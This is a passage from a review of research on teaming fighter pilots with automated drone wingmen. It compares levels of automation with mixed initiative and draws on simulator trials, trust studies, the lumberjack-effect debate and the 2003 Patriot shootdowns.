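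Some pilots also entered settings they knew were wrong so that the critic would object and give them its own solution. This turned the critic into a slow proposal system, and when its solution was faulty, the pilots sent out wrong settings. Dudek suggests keeping criticism for rare, important decisions and using proposals for frequent ones. By that rule, a wingman on the SEAD mission might propose which radar to jam, but wait for the pilot to plan a strike before commenting on it. The trial didn't test rare decisions, though, so Dudek's suggestion is a reasonable guess.

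### Whether choice makes a team more adaptable

In all these trials, what pilots wanted from the agent varied with the person and the situation. The 2021 trial mainly shows differences between people. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Manned-Unmanned Teaming Concept for Fighter Jet Missions* (Schwerd and Schulte, 2020), which summarises the institute's fighter trials, describes differences between situations. Pilots chose a high level of automation when time was short, and they used low-level control to improve on the agent's solutions. The paper gives no figures for this.

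Pilots may use a choice without doing better because of it. Dudek tested whether pilots do better when they can choose how to give orders, which is a different matter from how much they delegate. Eight fighter pilots delegated tasks by touch gestures, by voice, or by looking at an object and pressing a button on the stick or throttle. Dudek prescribed the method in some missions and let the pilots choose in others. When they could choose, they used voice for 76% of the tasks, gaze for 22% and touch for 2%. They tended to switch from gaze to voice when objects crowded together on the display.

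When pilots could choose how to give orders, their typical performance fell between the results for the prescribed methods, but it varied less and they reported the lowest workload. They did not always choose the method that suited the situation. When Dudek added a side task that required listening and speaking, pilots went from giving 64% of their orders by voice to 81%, even though voice interfered with that task more than the other methods did. So having a choice may help pilots when one method stops working, rather than make their orders faster on average.

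Having more options also gives pilots more chances to make mistakes. In another of Dudek's trials, ten fighter pilots used the whole system, with three drones, to attack two missile launchers and then support troops on the ground. Dudek reviewed the recordings with them and judged that they had used the system's functions correctly in 178 cases, wrongly in 39, and for an unintended purpose in 2. In another 22 cases, they had not used a function that would have helped.

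These trials can't show whether levels of automation or mixed initiative adapts better, because the systems combined them. In the 2021 trial, pilots chose how much detail to give, which is adaptable automation, but they also changed the plan when the agent pointed out a conflict, which is mixed initiative. The helicopter agent started exchanges unasked, and the commander's answer changed the plan, but designers had set the agent's usual level of automation for each situation beforehand. The 2020 agent stayed at one level for a whole mission, yet it still opened an exchange each time a missile site appeared.

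## Where does the pilot's attention go under each model?

The Munich trials mostly measured how quickly pilots planned and how hard the work felt. But a wingman also takes up attention between decisions, when the pilot checks on it or answers its messages. The 2024 version of the Norwegian comparison suggests that levels of automation may take more of the pilot's attention than mixed initiative, even though mixed initiative involves more talking.

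Under levels of automation, the pilot hands whole subtasks to the wingman, and the rest of the mission depends on them. If the wingman has to jam the northern radar before the F-35 approaches the launcher, the pilot needs to know whether the jamming is working. Under mixed initiative, the wingman's help can be optional. For example, it might send a radar's position, which the pilot can use or ignore. The pilot then depends less on the wingman and has less to keep track of.

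This claim compares a wingman the mission needs with one it can do without. If nobody else can jam the northern radar, the pilot has to know whether it is jammed, regardless of how the pilot and wingman agreed on the job. A level of automation can also require the wingman to report, as level 7 does, which would spare the pilot some checking. The claim also seems to conflict with the same article's point that a wingman on a pre-planned task needs little attention in flight. It is most plausible for tasks whose failure would disrupt the rest of the plan and might go unreported.

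Mixed initiative takes the pilot's attention in a different way, by interrupting. A message makes the pilot stop, work out what it refers to, decide on an answer and return to the earlier task. In complex missions, the messages may add up to what Stensrud and colleagues call "transaction overload". Nobody appears to have compared the demands of checking and interruption on a fighter pilot with a wingman. The evidence comes from experiments that each tested part of the question.

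### Keeping watch over an automated task

In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested whether a pilot has more attention to spare after handing a whole task to automation or only part of it. Twelve pilots flew a simulator built into a converted Agwagon crop-sprayer. Their three tasks were to follow a path drawn on the display, to correct any of five lights and four gauges that went wrong, and to find ground targets and fire the right weapon at each.

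Only the targeting was automated. Under full automation, the computer found the target, identified it and fired. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot fired. In other trials, the pilots did everything by hand.

The pilots had less to do under full automation but took longer to react to the lights and gauges (3.81 seconds, against 3.28 under partial automation). One possible explanation, from earlier work Hancock cites, is that fully automating a task turns it into a monitoring task, and people are poor at monitoring for long. This fits the Norwegian claim about subtasks handed over entirely.

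The pilots followed the flight path most accurately under full automation, less accurately under partial automation and least accurately by hand. However, they reacted more slowly under full automation than under partial automation. Both differences between full and partial automation were only just statistically significant, and neither form of automation produced reaction times significantly different from those in the manual trials. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release, but concedes that it is hard to say how many milliseconds of reaction time are worth a given loss of tracking accuracy.

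Hancock also made the pilots watch the fully automated task by warning them that they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Counting may have slowed their reactions, but it is still a reasonable stand-in for supervising a wingman that attacks on its own, because a pilot responsible for the result would have to keep some kind of count. The pilots monitored the computer well. It chose a wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, and under full automation they failed to note such an error only once.

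Hancock had expected full automation to feel more stressful, since the pilot would be responsible for a shot without controlling it, but workload ratings did not differ between conditions. The trials lasted only four to six minutes, though, and few of the problems the pilots faced resembled combat. The pilots' experience ranged from just under 100 flight hours to 5,500.

### Six mixes of aircraft

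Handing over a whole task looked better in a trial that the Munich institute reported in 2020, except when the pilots had to recall what had happened. After two days of training, eight active German Air Force pilots each flew six missions in a fighter simulator, from takeoff to landing. Each pilot flew three kinds of mission, each with two different mixes of aircraft. The pilots rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, where 100% is the maximum.

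| Mission | Aircraft flying with the fighter | Average workload |
|---|---|---|
| Find a few mobile targets, with all defences known | Several combat drones | 34% |
| | One combat drone and a swarm of about ten small drones | 30% |
| Find an urgent target, with some defences unknown | Several combat drones | 36.5% |
| | The same combat drones and a swarm of about ten | 36.5% |
| Suppress a belt of air defences | Several combat drones, free to attack sites inside a set area | 42% |
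| | The same number of combat drones and a swarm of about ten decoys | 49% |

In the search for an urgent target, adding the swarm more than doubled the number of aircraft but did not increase the average workload. The pilot dealt with the whole swarm as a single team member, represented by one software agent. A pilot's workload may therefore depend more on how many parties need instructions than on how many drones are in the air.

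The mission against the belt of defences is the closest to the SEAD example. In one version, the pilot drew an area on the map, and each combat drone could independently choose and attack missile sites inside it. The SEAD profile allows less automation than this for a strike. Workload averaged about 42%, compared with 49% in the other version, but in the debriefing six of the eight pilots could no longer name the number and type of missile systems they had met. The researchers concluded that giving the drones more autonomy inevitably makes their work less transparent to the pilot.

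The comparison can't support such a firm conclusion, because the other version also added the decoy swarm. The decoys were meant to provoke the enemy into exposing its radars, and they made the mission busier. Search radars detected the team for an average of 1,250 seconds, compared with 565 without the decoys, and this probably caused some of the extra workload. The researchers also give no recall figure for the version with decoys. If five or six pilots forgot the missile sites in that version too, the drones' freedom to attack had little effect on recall.

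Forgetting the sites may not matter much if the drones have destroyed them, but it matters a great deal if some have survived, because the team had to cross the same belt on the way home. A pilot who has lost track of the sites also lacks information needed to decide well when to take a job back from the drones. Stensrud and colleagues make a similar point about surveillance drones, where an operator's decision to work more closely with the machines may be flawed if the operator's picture of the situation is inaccurate.

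### How the pilots spent the mission

According to *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), the greatest challenge of flight-testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft was the moment when the job changed "in a single keystroke" from pilot to handler. The Munich trial, which gives some idea of what a handler does, used an eye tracker to follow the pilots' gaze and software that combined the gaze data with a model of their tasks to infer what they were doing.

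| Activity | Share of mission time |
|---|---|
| Assessing the tactical situation | 53% |
| Flying and navigating | 46% |
| Monitoring the drones | 32% |
| Planning the mission | 27% |

The shares add up to 158% because the activities overlapped. They appear to come from the mission with known defences and several combat drones, one of the easier missions. The time spent flying varied widely because some pilots flew by hand and others used the autopilot.

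Planning and monitoring together took more time than flying, though some of that time was probably counted twice. The researchers report that the pilots trusted the drones enough to keep monitoring to a minimum, but it still took almost a third of the mission, which is a lot. A wingman that alerted the pilot only when something went wrong might reduce that share, provided the pilot believed that silence meant all was well. The trial didn't test such a wingman.

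### What a pilot remembers of a plan

In the institute's trial of shared drones, helicopter pilots handled requests faster when the planning agent proposed a solution, but afterwards were worse at marking where their drones were. Roth and Schulte also asked the pilots to draw an area around each position to show how unsure they were. The areas were about 30% larger after a single proposal than after planning by hand, and about 64% larger than when the agent had offered several alternatives. These differences weren't statistically significant either. The pilots seem to have realised that they had lost track of their drones, and some said so.

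Pilots who were given alternative solutions often switched back and forth between them. The map changed each time, so they had to take in a new picture and check it, which would explain why this condition had the highest workload rating. If the same effort makes pilots remember the plan, a designer who removed all of it would also reduce their awareness.

More automation doesn't always reduce awareness. In the meta-analysis on drone swarms that Ernst and colleagues cite, it seemed to reduce workload and improve awareness. Steering dozens of drones leaves an operator little attention for the wider situation, so automating the steering can improve awareness. The helicopter pilots had only three drones and never had to steer them, so they had less to gain from automation. Roth and Schulte also suggest that pilots may pay less attention to a drone while it works for somebody else.

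### How much the machine should explain

An agent could show the pilot more about what it is doing, so that the pilot doesn't have to work it out. Helicopter crews had found some proposals from the institute's planning agent hard to understand. In *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design* (2018), Schmitt, Roth and colleagues redesigned the proposals to help the operator see what the agent planned to do, understand why, and predict what would follow. In an experiment, the more transparent agent improved situation awareness and performance, but trust ratings showed no change.

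An experiment by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory found the opposite. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 Army aviators four tasks to do at once on a simple simulator: respond to warning lights, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, keep a moving circle on a target and keep two fuel tanks near a set level. When an aviator's workload was too high, a program could take over one of the tasks. It calculated workload from the combination of tasks under way, not from the aviator's heart rate or gaze, and picked the task whose removal should help most.

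The researchers varied two features of the program. A transparent display showed more about the automation's state and reasons than an opaque one. In a voluntary handoff, the program suggested taking over a task and the aviator decided, while in a forced handoff it took over automatically. Every aviator worked with all four combinations.

Transparent displays increased workload (p = 0.002), although Vogl and colleagues had predicted a decrease. The aviators also did worse on questions about what was happening and what would happen next. They had to read the display on top of doing four other tasks. In Munich, an explanation could help the pilot judge a plan for several aircraft, whereas an aviator probably needs little explanation of why a program has taken over the fuel tanks. This may explain the opposite results, although the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

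The aviators rated their understanding of the situation almost the same with each display. Unlike the helicopter pilots with larger circles of uncertainty, they don't seem to have noticed the loss, so a designer who relied on their opinions would have missed it too.

### Asking before taking over

The handoffs in this experiment come closest to directly comparing the two models. A forced handoff is adaptive automation. A voluntary handoff is a very limited form of mixed initiative, because the machine starts an exchange and the aviator's answer decides who does the job. The exchange doesn't cover anything else a wingman might negotiate.

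Vogl and colleagues found that voluntary handoffs, which the aviator has to agree to, had no clear overall effect on workload (p = 0.205). They had expected a reduction, although reading and answering each suggestion should take attention. Aviators did understand what was going on much better with voluntary handoffs (p < 0.001). An aviator who agrees to a handoff knows that it is coming and doesn't have to work out afterwards what has changed.

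Consent also affected where the aviators looked. They looked less at tasks the program had taken over when the handoff was voluntary than when it was forced, though the difference was statistically significant only for the fuel tanks. Vogl and colleagues interpret the reduced checking as well-placed trust, but it could also be complacency. Either way, taking a second to answer a suggestion may save the pilot several glances later, which gives the Norwegian claim some indirect support.

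The aviators' workload was highest with voluntary handoffs and transparent displays, when the machine both asked for consent and explained its reasons, and roughly the same in the other three combinations. Yet most designers of mixed-initiative systems have in mind an agent that proposes a change and gives its reasons. Vogl and colleagues recommend asking for consent by default and reserving forced handoffs for emergencies. They also recommend keeping the display sparse in demanding phases of flight and giving explanations in training or when the pilot requests them.

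On the SEAD mission, the wingman would then offer to take over the jamming of site two and explain why only if the pilot asked. This seems sensible for a simple swap, but the pilot may need the reasons to judge a proposal to reorder the whole attack, which is closer to what the Munich agent offered. The American report's findings aren't entirely consistent either. One statistical analysis associates forced handoffs with better comprehension, although the direct comparisons favour voluntary ones. Its aviators also used a basic simulator with no enemy and no wingman.

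### Watching an autopilot in a dogfight

The pilot may also have to watch their own aircraft. Researchers at the University of Iowa have studied fighters in which software handles the manoeuvring while the pilot does other work. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, looked for the phases of air combat that raise or lower the pilot's workload while an AI flies. The possible causes included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information on the cockpit displays. If workload rises and falls with the fight, a wingman could save its less urgent messages for the quieter phases.

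In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) studied participants in real aircraft during live combat manoeuvres, with software agents that only appeared to be in control. The participants had to divide their attention between the autopilot and other tasks that the combat scenario required. They did this with and without a new system for calibrating attention. With the system, they performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload.

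The result suggests that designers can make monitoring less demanding without changing how much the machine does. The experiment took place in real flight, with forces and distractions that a desktop simulator lacks. But it tested an aid to attention and kept the division of work the same in both conditions, so it isn't evidence for either model. Trust that rises along with performance isn't necessarily well placed, because an autopilot in a dogfight can fail in ways that these agents, which weren't really flying, could not.

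Schwerd and Schulte's *Fighter Cockpit Adaption to Online Situation Awareness Measurement* describes a related aid that uses eye tracking to estimate what the pilot is aware of during the flight and alerts the pilot to missed information. On the SEAD mission, the system might detect that the pilot hasn't looked at a new missile site and draw attention to it, but give no alert if the pilot has already seen it. This would reduce unnecessary interruptions under either model. However, an eye tracker can only show where the pilot looked, and a pilot can look straight at a symbol without understanding it.

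## When does the pilot come to depend on the machine?

A pilot can depend on a wingman in two ways. The mission may depend on the wingman to finish a job, such as jamming the northern radar before the F-35 comes within range. The pilot may also accept the wingman's judgement without checking it, for example by treating a contact as a missile launcher because the wingman labelled it one.

A pilot can depend on a machine without being complacent about it. For example, a pilot who needs the jamming but knows it may fail can watch for trouble and keep an escape route open. Pilots can also be complacent about a machine they could easily do without, such as when they believe all of the wingman's reports without checking them.

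### Needing the wingman to finish its job

Stensrud and colleagues argue that, "somewhat paradoxically", a fighter may depend more on its wingman under levels of automation than under mixed initiative, even though mixed initiative gives the machine a more equal role. Their reasoning, as with attention, is that under levels of automation the plan relies on the wingman for whole subtasks, while mixed initiative can make the wingman's help optional.

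The argument works because Stensrud and colleagues introduce mixed initiative as a way to relax the requirement that the wingman complete whole subtasks. A planner could relax that requirement without negotiation, for example by having the wingman search at level 7 while the F-35 searches too. Negotiation can also end in a firm commitment. Once the pilot has agreed that the wingman will jam the northern radar and has turned towards the launcher, the mission depends on the jamming as much as if a planner had assigned it. Mixed initiative lets the pilot and wingman make this commitment later, with more information, but doesn't remove the need for it.

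A backup reduces this kind of dependence under either model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wingman has three jobs and a 90% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. If the F-35 can take over any failed job and complete it half the time, the chance of success rises to 95% for each job and about 86% for all three. Under levels of automation, the planner has to arrange the backup beforehand. Under mixed initiative, the pilot and wingman may find one in flight if the wingman reports the failure in time. Either way, the F-35 has to stay close enough to step in, so it spends more time in the airspace that the wingman was supposed to keep it out of.

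### Trusting the wingman's silence

With mixed initiative, the pilot also comes to depend on the machine to decide when to report. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 threats appear over a series of SEAD missions and the wingman reports 90 of them. A pilot who keeps searching finds 6 of the other 10, while a pilot who takes no report as an all-clear misses all 10.

The complacent pilot still misses fewer threats than a pilot without a wingman, who would miss 40 if the same 60% success rate applied to all 100. Complacency is tempting because trusting the wingman has worked 90 times, and the temptation grows as the wingman improves. If it reports 99 threats out of 100, a pilot who keeps searching finds only 0.6 extra threats on average, for the same effort. Whether it is complacent to stop searching then depends on what else the pilot could do with that attention and how much harm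 one missed launcher would do. The 60% figure is probably too high, since a launcher hidden well enough to escape the wingman may escape the pilot too.

Silence is also weaker evidence over a large area than over a small one. Suppose ten independent sectors each have a 20% chance of containing a threat, and a wingman reports 90% of threats and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing in one sector, the chance of a threat there falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. If it reports nothing in all ten, the chance that at least one contains a threat is still about 22%.

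The wingman may also be silent because it detected a radar but withheld the report as unnecessary, or because the enemy jammed its link. Under Horvitz's rule, it may need more confidence before it interrupts a busy pilot, so it would hold back more reports when the pilot has the least time to search.

Levels of automation can create the same problem. At level 7 on the 1978 scale, the computer always reports, so a missing report is a warning. But a level 9 wingman decides whether to report, so the pilot depends on its judgement as much as under mixed initiative. The rule for reporting therefore matters more here than the choice between levels and mixed initiative.

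Pilots have difficulty noticing what a wingman doesn't report. The National Academies note that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. An unreported launcher could easily be all four. A display explaining the wingman's reasoning wouldn't help much, because it only works once the pilot is looking at it.

### More automation, worse failures

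Researchers call one version of this problem the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while it works, but leaves people worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They also describe the meta-analysis of 18 experiments behind it, which several of them published in 2014.

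The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment from less to more automation, then calculated the correlation between that ranking and the ranking of people's results. A correlation of 1 means results always rose with automation, and −1 means they always fell.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
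| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Rated workload | −0.24 |

All the results except the one for workload were statistically significant. The breakdown result concerns people who suddenly had to do the job by hand, so it is about losing a machine they needed. The awareness result partly covers unchecked trust, because its measure of lost awareness included following wrong advice.

Six of the experiments compared automation that helps people analyse information with automation that helps them choose an action. In those six, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. These results suggest that, on the SEAD mission, a wingman that only shows the radars' locations would be safer than one that recommends which radars to jam. But the −0.90 seems to come from just two experiments, so it is weak support for a design rule.

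### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning had already pointed out that few of the 18 experiments used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they analysed how licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant, with varying amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. More automation didn't reduce their workload or make them worse at handling failures.

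Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A working system that helps operators deal with faults might well improve their response. In a proper test, the procedure system would have omitted a step or recommended a wrong one.

Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect on failures. Finally, the operators reported more trouble with being "out of the loop" when automation was higher, and Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight.

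Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe the same experiment along with three others that led to their doubts. In another test of automated procedures, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on handling failures, awareness or workload. That test was limited because most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, worked alone instead of in crews, and didn't have to use the procedure system. In a third study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers identified 17 moments in the data when operators had probably lost track, but concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

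The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. A 2018 table by Jamieson and Skraaning lists the valve experiment's result under routine performance, but the 2019 article treats it as failure performance. Both labels make some sense, because the plant had failed but the procedure system was working normally. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their answer to Wickens and colleagues, Jamieson and Skraaning stand by their conclusion and still warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open, which seems right, because the experiment didn't test what happens when the procedure system fails.

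### From the control room to the cockpit

Each side of this dispute applies to part of the SEAD mission. When a new missile site appears and the wingman works normally, the situation resembles the failed valve, and more automation may well help. The laboratory experiments are more relevant when the wingman mistakes a decoy for a launcher, because the automation itself has failed.

Most participants in those experiments were students doing simple tasks, and a trained pilot should know much more about when a system is likely to be wrong. But many of the experiments required people to do several things at once, as pilots must. Nuclear operators are experts, but they work in crews and can check one another, while a single-seat fighter pilot has nobody else in the cockpit to notice a mistake. The operators also had nobody trying to deceive their automation, as an enemy might in combat.

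The experiment in the meta-analysis that came closest to a cockpit tested airline pilots in a full simulator. More automation improved their routine performance. The meta-analysis also cites the experiment as an example of the trade-off, but has no figure from it for pilots who had to take over after a breakdown. It is reasonable to expect some lumberjack effect in a fighter when the wingman's own judgement fails, but the evidence doesn't show how large it would be or at which level of automation it would begin.

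### Trust in a wingman's recommendations

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used a mission very like the SEAD example to test advice that was sometimes wrong. The participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed wingmen from a tablet in the cockpit.

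Every mission had five contacts, each a real target or a decoy. The tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, and participants were told to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could open the data from individual drones to check the score. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right. In two of the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile, and participants had the second task of avoiding them.

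Participants rated their trust on the tablet throughout, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were accurate or started out accurate, and 2.37 where they were poor or started out poor (p < 0.01). In the missions with better recommendations, participants also followed more of them and were better at telling targets from decoys. They noticed bad advice but couldn't fully make up for it.

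Scielzo and Lin also report that early accuracy anchored trust, which didn't change significantly when accuracy changed later in the mission. If so, a wingman that starts well could keep a pilot's trust after the enemy has begun to fool it. But in the missions where accuracy changed, the first three recommendations were all accurate or all inaccurate and the last two were the opposite, so average trust may have followed the majority rather than first impressions. The paper is also inconsistent about the schedule. According to the text, one mission began with three accurate recommendations and another had none, but a table numbers the mission with none differently and has the mixed one begin with only two. The trust ratings fit the text better.

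A trust rating doesn't measure how much someone checks. The ratings made during the missions had no significant relation to performance, although scores on a questionnaire after each mission correlated with correct identification (r = 0.41) and with following recommendations (r = 0.48). Participants could also learn how reliable the system was unusually easily, because most of its advice in the poor missions was wrong and they found out after every decision whether it had been right. A combat pilot may fly for months with an automated wingman that is nearly always right, and may never learn whether a contact was a decoy.

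Both researchers work for CAE USA, which funded the study. CAE sells simulators and training. The paper recommends a trust measure that the company helped to develop, and it argues that training for such teams has gaps. The difference in trust is large and shouldn't be dismissed because of these interests, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the study. The study also doesn't compare levels of automation with mixed initiative. The tablet always showed a score and left the decision to the human, so nobody had to work out what it meant when the tablet showed nothing.

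### Keeping dependence in line with reliability

A planner can use levels of automation to build checks into the plan, as the SEAD profile does for the target list. The planner can also set the level for each task according to the wingman's measured reliability at it. A wingman that is good at finding radars but poor at recognising decoys would search alone but need the pilot's approval to classify anything. A PACT contract could lower the level in flight if the wingman's reports began to conflict with the F-35's sensor data, much as it does when chaff runs low.

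Planners can also schedule periods of manual work. The National Academies cite studies in which alternating between manual and automated control improved people's engagement and helped them keep their skills. For a fighter pilot, this probably belongs mostly in training, where the wingman's failures would be less dangerous than over a missile site. Pilots would practise taking a job back and see what kinds of mistakes the wingman makes.

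A required approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the pilot can press the button without examining the target. The risk is greatest when many requests arrive and nearly all are correct. Automation that acts without approval can have a similar effect, and the National Academies warn that even the system that keeps fighters from hitting the ground may make pilots complacent.

Mixed initiative lets the pilot focus on checking uncertain cases. A wingman could flag a contact it has classified as a launcher with only 60% confidence and prompt the pilot to look at that one, instead of seeking approval for every contact. This works only if the confidence scores are accurate, and in the CAE study the confidence score misled people.

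Asking for the pilot's consent may help too. In the experiment with Army aviators, Vogl and colleagues found that the way a program took over a task clearly affected a set of trust measures (p = 0.002), with better results when the aviator had to agree. Showing more of the program's reasoning did not clearly raise trust (p = 0.098). To show that this trust was well placed, a researcher would have to compare how much people check the automation with how often it is wrong.

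The best remedy for silence combines parts of both models. The wingman could report at fixed times which sectors it has searched and how well, even when it has found nothing, and still propose changes in between. The pilot could then tell an unsearched sector from a clear one, and would know from a missed report that the link was broken. Under radio silence the wingman couldn't send these reports, so the pilot would have to assume that nobody had searched its sectors.

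## Where does each model break down in a military team?

Levels of automation fail in a military team mainly when the mission no longer resembles the one the planner expected. For mixed initiative to work, the team needs time to talk, a working radio link and permission to rearrange the work, and in combat it may have none of these.

The best-documented failure of the levels-of-automation model comes from ground-based air defence, not aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew.

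### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (level 5 on the 1978 scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could accept a high risk of mistakes, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is easier to confuse one object with another. Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's research into Patriot operators after the shootdowns, adds that automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions.

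A Defense Science Board inquiry (2005) found that the IFF (identification friend or foe) radio system, used to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

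The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for such a protocol. But in 30 days of war, the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, alongside about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. They engaged all nine missiles, none of which did any damage, and two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake per 20,000 friendly flights, but because there were so few missiles, friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets, or 18%. Even if an operator had good reason to trust the system in general, that trust could be misplaced when it reported a missile.

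*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait with a faulty IFF, most likely because of a power failure that gave the crew no warning. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. The procedures for aircraft with a failed IFF only helped crews that knew about the failure.

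The battery's crew did decide to fire, but they had little basis for any other choice. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. That training had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. Hawley sees the same weakness in the military's requirement for "positive human control", which officials consider satisfied even by "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

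The way the crew worked with the automation was one of many causes. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including weak rules of engagement and a flight route planned without regard to where the batteries were. It also concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown. US investigators blamed the failed IFF too. They found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

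In the F/A-18 case, the level of automation stayed the same after the situation had changed. Commanders wanted a second look before any further launch, so the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The officer didn't know, or had forgotten, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire. An interceptor launched at the false track and homed in on the F/A-18 instead.

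According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found instead that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. Whichever account is right, a wingman could create the same danger that Hawley describes. If its strike level were 6 and only a safety switch kept it from attacking, a pilot who flipped the switch to prepare for an attack would start the attack.

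Lowering the level of automation then caused a different problem. The Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a battery to get approval, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, but it wanted changes to the software, displays and training as well.

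More communication might have saved the Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought that more information would probably have helped the crew recognise the aircraft as friendly. In the F/A-18 case, however, communication made things worse. Operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and hearing each other's reports made them "increasingly confident". Wingmen with the same software could likewise all mistake a decoy for a launcher, so their agreement would give the pilot very little evidence that it was one.

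### More questions than a pilot can answer

Mixed initiative can fail because the pilot runs out of time. In a hypothetical example, four wingmen each make two requests a minute, and the pilot needs six seconds to answer each one. Answering them takes 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 seconds of every minute, which leaves 12 seconds for flying, looking for threats and everything else. If the pilot also needs 1.5 seconds to get back to the interrupted job after each request, the eight requests use up the whole minute.

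Requests also have to wait for each other. If they arrive at random and the pilot answers them in order, the average wait before the pilot starts on a request is

ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where s is the time an answer takes and ρ is the share of the pilot's time spent answering.

| Wingmen | Time spent answering, per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 s | 0.75 s |
| 2 | 24 s | 2 s |
| 3 | 36 s | 4.5 s |
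| 4 | 48 s | 12 s |
| 5 | 60 s | Keeps growing |

Going from three wingmen to four increases the pilot's work by a third but more than doubles the wait. A 12-second wait may be too long for a question about a radar that is already tracking the F-35. The formula also assumes that the pilot does nothing but answer questions, so real waits would be longer. These waits are one possible explanation for the high cost rating that Stensrud and colleagues gave mixed initiative.

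### Drones that negotiate with each other

Drones that make decisions among themselves can be hard for the pilot to follow or control, even though the pilot would have fewer questions to answer. The Munich institute's two early designs both showed this problem. Meitinger and Schulte tested the design with drones as partners in 2009, and Gangl and colleagues tested the one with drones as subordinates in 2013, so making the drones subordinates didn't solve it. Heilemann and colleagues summarise both trials but give no figures.

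A pilot can lose track of why drone wingmen are changing tasks. In an invented example, one drone finds a new radar and takes over the jamming from a second, which is then free to replace a third that is low on fuel. Each change makes sense, but the pilot sees three drones turn at once and doesn't know that a single radar caused it. Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016), in *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, warn that automated agents can become "strong and silent" if people can't observe what they are doing.

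A planning agent in the pilot's own aircraft can show the whole plan on one display, but the drones lose contact with it when the enemy jams their link to the fighter. Drones that negotiate among themselves could keep coordinating as long as they could reach each other, though the pilot would know even less about what they had agreed.

### When the link fails

Heilemann and colleagues regard jamming as an integral part of warfare, and because of jamming, nobody can guarantee a permanent link to a distant command station. This is a reason to put the human in a fighter near the drones, but an enemy can jam a short link too.

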